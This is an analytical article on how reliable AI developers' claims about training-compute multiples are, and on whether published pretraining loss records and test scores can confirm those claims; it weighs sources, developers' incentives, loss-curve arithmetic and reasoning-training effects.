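| Source | Models | Claimed multiple | Calculated multiple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | PaLM and GPT-3 | Roughly 8 | 8.0 | Accurate |
| Technical paper | Chinchilla and Gopher | 1 | 1.03 | Accurate |
| Technical paper | PaLM and U-PaLM, at similar performance | 2.35 | 2.33 | Accurate |
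| Technical paper | Llama 3 and Llama 2 | Almost 50 | 45 to 50 | Accurate |
| Technical paper | PaLM 2 and PaLM | More than 1 | About 2.9 | Correct, if the leak is right |
| Technical paper | Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.0 Ultra | Significantly less than 1 | About 0.3 | Probably correct |
| Launch post | Inflection-2.5 and GPT-4 | 0.4 | About 0.5 | Close, but uncertain |
| Executive's remark | Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4 | 1 or slightly more | About 2.4 | Unclear |
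| Forecast | Llama 4 and Llama 3 | Almost 10 | 1.4 | Wrong, if it meant one run |
| Forecast | Cursor's new model and Composer 2.5 | 10 | Perhaps 6 to 26 | Unresolved |

Technical papers have the best record by far. Developers usually know both totals and write the papers after the training run has finished. Readers can also repeat the arithmetic when a paper includes parameters and tokens. The more recent claims in this group are harder to get wrong, though, because Google gave a direction but no multiple. Its claim that PaLM 2 used "more" compute than PaLM would have been correct whether the ratio was 1.1 or 100.

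Launch posts are harder to check. The 0.5 for Inflection-2.5 is based on Epoch AI's rough estimates for both models. OpenAI's post about o3 and xAI's posts about Grok 3 and Grok 4 contain multiples, but nobody outside those companies knows both of the compute totals being compared. In these cases, the main danger is that a reader applies a correct number to the wrong quantity.

The reliability of executives' remarks depends on what the speaker knows. Hassabis could know how much compute Gemini had used, but had to rely on rumours about GPT-4. A remark comparing two of a company's own models should be more reliable, other things being equal. Even then, the multiple can depend on whether the speaker means operations or chips, as Musk's figures of 10 and 15 for Grok 3 show.

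Forecasts deserve the least weight. Zuckerberg's is one example, and OpenAI Japan's forecast of "100 times" GPT-4 is another. If it meant raw compute, it was far too high for GPT-5. Even GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, two years later, probably took only 28 to 67 times GPT-4's compute.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A large multiple can help a company justify its spending. Zuckerberg gave his forecast to investors who wanted to know why Meta was buying so much computing capacity. Cursor used compute as a selling point, telling customers that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and that SpaceX's cluster would remove the limit. Large numbers may also help attract researchers, who need chips for their own experiments.

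Developers also sometimes benefit from making a compute figure sound small. Hassabis made his remark about GPT-4 after the interviewer suggested that other companies got more out of their compute than Google DeepMind did, so a lower total for Gemini helped his answer. A few sentences later, he said that Google would probably have the most compute "by far" of any research lab that year. The two statements don't conflict, since one is about a training run and the other is about a whole company's chips, but each describes Google's compute in the way that flatters the company.

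Regulation gives developers another reason to keep the total low, because a company near the EU's compute threshold benefits from counting as little as the rules allow. Claims of matching an older model with less compute, such as Meta's for Muse Spark, also appeal to customers who associate efficiency with low prices.

Because developers have incentives both to overstate and to understate compute, an analyst can't correct every claim by the same factor. Asking which answer would have suited the speaker is more useful. Google's statement that PaLM 2 used more compute than PaLM is credible partly because Google was promoting the model as small and efficient, and the statement didn't support that message. There is more reason to be cautious about Zuckerberg's forecast, because it supported the spending he was defending.

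These incentives may affect which statistic a developer chooses, as with Grok 4, more than whether it is accurate. None of the technical papers checked contains a clearly false multiple. Inventing a figure would be risky because employees know the real total, and some later move to competitors or speak publicly.

### How far a small sample carries

Five of the claims from technical papers held up on reasonably good evidence, but five is a small sample. Even if only 55% of such claims were accurate, five independent ones would all hold up about one time in twenty. These five are also not independent, because Google or DeepMind made four of them, and three of those four use the same compute figure for PaLM.

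The claims that outsiders can check are also not a random sample. Epoch AI counts models over a compute threshold only if they are publicly announced, notable and documented well enough for an estimate. To check a multiple, an analyst needs two such models and a stated ratio between them. Developers that publish parameter and token counts have a strong reason to state multiples accurately, because they know readers can recalculate them. Developers that publish only the multiple don't face that check, so their claims could be much less accurate.

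Another problem is that the four accurate numerical claims date from 2022 to 2024, when pretraining still accounted for nearly all of a model's training compute and developers hardly needed to say which phases they were counting. By 2026, some developers were using more compute after pretraining than during it, so even a ratio calculated as carefully as Meta's could mislead readers if the developer didn't say which phases it covered.

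Zuckerberg's forecast shows that a specific, public statement from the head of a leading developer can be wrong by a factor of seven when an analyst reads it as a multiple of one training run. The sample can't show what share of forecasts miss by that much. An error of 10 to 20% is a reasonable working assumption for a retrospective multiple in a technical paper that names both models and the phase. For a forecast, the range should include the possibility that compute barely grows.

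## Can a model's loss or test scores confirm a claimed multiple?

When a developer publishes neither parameters nor tokens, outsiders can't recalculate its multiple as they can Meta's. They can still estimate it from how far the loss fell between models, because loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and compare the estimate with the developer's claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss records for their models in late 2026. Analysts can use these records to detect a badly wrong claim about pretraining, but not to distinguish a factor of 7 from a factor of 15. The records also reflect effective compute rather than raw compute. Test scores are weaker evidence, because reasoning training can raise them a lot with little compute.

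### From a fall in loss to a multiple

Only part of a model's loss responds to compute. The rest is the floor, the constant c in OpenAI's curve for GPT-4, which remains however long a developer trains because some text is unpredictable. The part above the floor is called the reducible loss. Suppose it is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, an illustrative value. Then

compute multiple = (old reducible loss / new reducible loss)²⁰

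where 20 is 1 divided by 0.05. Ten times the compute leaves 89% of the reducible loss, a cut of 11%. A hundred times leaves 79%.

The twentieth power magnifies any error in the estimated reduction in loss. A 9% reduction implies 6.6 times the compute, and a 13% reduction implies 16 times. An analyst whose estimate is off by two percentage points therefore can't tell whether a claim of "ten times" was accurate or off by more than half.

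The exponent matters about as much. The same 11% cut would imply 18 times the compute if the exponent were −0.04, and 7 times if it were −0.06. A developer can measure its own exponent by training small models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but outsiders usually have to use one measured on another company's models.

Even with the right exponent and floor, the formula gives a multiple of effective compute, because it counts a better training method as extra compute. It can also underestimate the number of operations used in training. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the same compute, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Such a model takes more compute to reach a given loss than the formula assumes.

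### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the losses of the company's base models before any reasoning training. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards and acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

Log-perplexity is another name for loss, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5's log-perplexity was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are 2.7 and 2.5. A later model at about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

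OpenAI gave no floor and no exponent, and the implied multiples depend heavily on both. The table keeps the exponent at −0.05 and tries three floors:

| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | GPT-4 to the later model (0.91 to 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 280 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 9,000 |

The spread is somewhat exaggerated, because a curve with a higher floor usually needs a steeper exponent to fit the same models, and a steeper exponent lowers the multiple. But rounding adds further error. With a floor of 0.3, losses that round to 0.91 and 0.76 are consistent with any multiple from about 190 to 410.

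These multiples also don't show how many operations OpenAI used. Suppose the later model had as much pretraining as GPT-6 Astra, which probably took 28 to 67 times GPT-4's compute. Better methods would account for a further factor of 4 to 10 if the floor is 0.3, and more than 100 if it is 0.5. With no floor, they would have contributed almost nothing in over three years, which is hard to believe. The loss figures are compatible with the hardware estimate, but only because the floor is unknown and the multiple depends so heavily on it.

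The loss measurements may also be unreliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models since GPT-4o divide text into tokens. If each new token covers 5% more text, the loss per token rises by about 5% even though the model predicts the text equally well. If the loss has no floor, that rise would hide the improvement from a 2.7-fold increase in compute.

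OpenAI also admits that its test set is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. The test data is OpenAI's own code, so a developer could improve the result by putting more code into the training text. The choice of test text can greatly affect the result, as it did in Magic's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

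### The sudden fall in 2026

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and most of the fall in loss is recent. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses in OpenAI's chart, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

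Steady growth in compute would not produce such a pattern. Each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute falls should shrink. The growth in compute, the training methods or the measurement must have changed.

In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, a problem that SemiAnalysis also describes. A model nicknamed Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could increase the size of its runs several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually put the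 largest runs at three or four months, so there was time for a larger run between the two models.

gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, not an established fact. A rough calculation supports it. With a floor of 0.3 and an exponent of −0.05, a fall of 0.022 from GPT-4's level corresponds to a doubling of effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 to a factor of about 370. Two years at the slow rate and one at the fast rate would multiply effective compute by about 1,500, or 11-fold a year on average. Redwood Research expected growth of nearly 16-fold a year, so the whole period looks fairly normal even though neither part of it does.

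The calculation is sensitive to the assumed floor, and with no floor the average drops to about fivefold a year. It also assumes a full year at the fast rate, while the data after the break cover only about nine months. But it shows why an analyst should not infer a multiple from the steep part of the curve alone. If OpenAI released two years of improvements in a few months, the loss fell quickly without any training run being hundreds of times larger than the last.

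Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence that pretraining still brings improvements. That conclusion is safer than a claim about any particular multiple because it depends only on the direction of the change.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with a loss curve for his company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He is more doubtful about basing a limit on AI development on it, partly because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

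METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits gw's account that OpenAI had a backlog to clear.

A reader can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their values. As Techkoll reports from METR's analysis, the companies used different test data. Some text is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.8 on one company's data could reflect a weaker model than a loss of 0.9 on the other's. The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. Measuring loss in bits per byte, as Magic did, corrects for differences in tokens but not in test data.

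Loss records therefore can't yet be used to check claims about a rival's compute. If Anthropic said that a model had used twice as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, comparing the two models' loss records would not show whether the claim was true. Both companies would have to test their base models on the same private text to make the losses comparable. Even then, the comparison would reflect their training methods as well as their compute.

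### Why test scores are weaker evidence

Test scores are easier to obtain than losses, since anyone with access to a model can measure them. But the scores depend on every training phase and on how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers.

Models with similar pretraining losses can have very different capability scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists o3 at 147 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, so Lorica's figure may come from another version of the index. With either figure, the gap is about as large as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

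Epoch AI has estimated how much more pretraining compute a developer would need to match the improvement from reasoning training. It first fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It then found the compute at which the curve reached the score of a reasoning model, such as o1, and divided that figure by the compute of GPT-4o, which it took to be the corresponding model without reasoning training.

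On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, o1 got the score that the curve predicted for about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, Epoch AI's central estimate of this multiple was about ten, with a range from 1 to 100. But it thinks the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

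An analyst who inferred o1's compute from its GPQA score would therefore greatly overestimate it. The estimate would be nine times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o, or 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If o1 took 20% more compute than GPT-4o, the true figure would be only 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The score would appear to confirm a claim of "ten times the compute" that overstated the multiple by a factor of more than seven.

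The size of the error depends on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its longest thinking time, the estimated gain was four times as large on a mock AIME mathematics exam as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location. Mathematics and programming benefit most, probably because a computer can check the answers during training.

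Epoch AI warns that its method is rough because it had few models to fit, leaked test problems may have raised some scores, and the pairs are partly guesswork. For example, o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The curve also leaves out other improvements in training methods, so it probably understates the gain from reasoning. Still, test scores would be a reliable guide to compute only if the gain were close to 1, and on mathematics and science tests it clearly isn't.

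Trends in scores have the same weakness as individual scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

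The speed-up in scores began in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or in one of its own. An analyst would therefore have dated a surge in compute to 2024 using scores, but to 2026 using loss.

METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that had less review than its reports. Models may differ in how well they use extra text to reason before answering, and progress in that skill can raise scores even when the base model hardly improves. OpenAI's models have relied on these two sources of progress in different proportions over time, and both indexes allow long answers. On this view, OpenAI could have improved its base models quickly in 2026 without scores rising any faster than before.

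In a 2026 comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suggests that large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later, may have caused both changes. If so, a sudden jump in a company's scores may reflect when it adopted a method more than the size of its latest training run.

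### Training longer or thinking longer

A developer can raise a reasoning model's score by doing more reinforcement learning or by letting the finished model write more before it answers. Ord compared these methods using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME scores against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute, both on a logarithmic scale covering about two orders of magnitude. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but readers can still compare the slopes.

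The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%. At half the slope, the same increase in reinforcement learning compute would add only about 30 percentage points, and gaining 60 would take a second hundredfold increase, or 10,000 times the compute in all. The later o3 chart fits this well, since the score rises by 62 points over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

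In general, multiplying inference compute by k has about the same effect on these charts as multiplying reinforcement learning by k²:

| Rise in AIME score | Reinforcement-learning compute | Or inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 10× | 3.2× |
| 30 points | 100× | 10× |
| 60 points | 10,000× | 100× |

If a new model scores 15 points higher than its predecessor, the developer may have done ten times as much reinforcement learning, or it may have let the model think about three times as long. OpenAI said it increased both by an order of magnitude for o3, which makes it especially hard to infer the increase in training from the score. Test results are more informative when both models write answers of similar length, but developers often don't report answer lengths.

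One objection to Ord's comparison is that the two kinds of compute are not really alternatives. Reasoning training teaches a model to make good use of a long answer, so some of the benefit of thinking longer comes from the training. Developers can also train the next model on the text that a model writes while thinking, and the next model may then reach the same score with less thinking. These points count against a general conclusion that reinforcement learning is inefficient, but they also make it even harder for an analyst to attribute a rise in score to one kind of compute and so recover a compute multiple.

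The charts also cover only one exam and one family of models. AIME scores can't exceed 100%, so the lines must flatten eventually. The amount of extra thinking needed to match a given increase in training may also be quite different for other tasks, such as writing software.

### Which claims loss can rule out

Loss is most useful as evidence against a claim that pretraining compute grew a great deal. If OpenAI's "order of magnitude" for o3 meant a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the reducible loss should have fallen by about 11%, but GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. This supports the reading that the tenfold increase applied to reasoning training, independently of the AIME chart.

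The record is also evidence against GPT-5 having had 100 times GPT-4's compute. With a floor of 0.3, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would have lowered the loss from 0.91 to about 0.78, and no such drop had appeared by GPT-5.2. The change in tokens could hide a drop that large only if each new token covered about 16% more text, which is a lot for English or code. OpenAI could have used the operations inefficiently, by training a small model on an enormous amount of text, but its shortage of chips makes that unlikely too.

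Almost no result can rule out a more modest claim. If the loss fell by an amount that suggests a tenfold increase, the true multiple of effective compute could easily be 5 or 20, and the raw multiple could be even smaller. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses more than a year apart. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.5 with less than a third of GPT-4.5's operations. It could also have used the same number of operations to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

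Loss can't be used to check a multiple that applies only to reasoning training, such as Cursor's "over 20x" for Composer 1.5. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but barely changed loss. If xAI published equal losses for Grok 3 and Grok 4, they would support its slide showing equal pretraining for the two models, but they wouldn't show how much reinforcement learning had grown, if at all.
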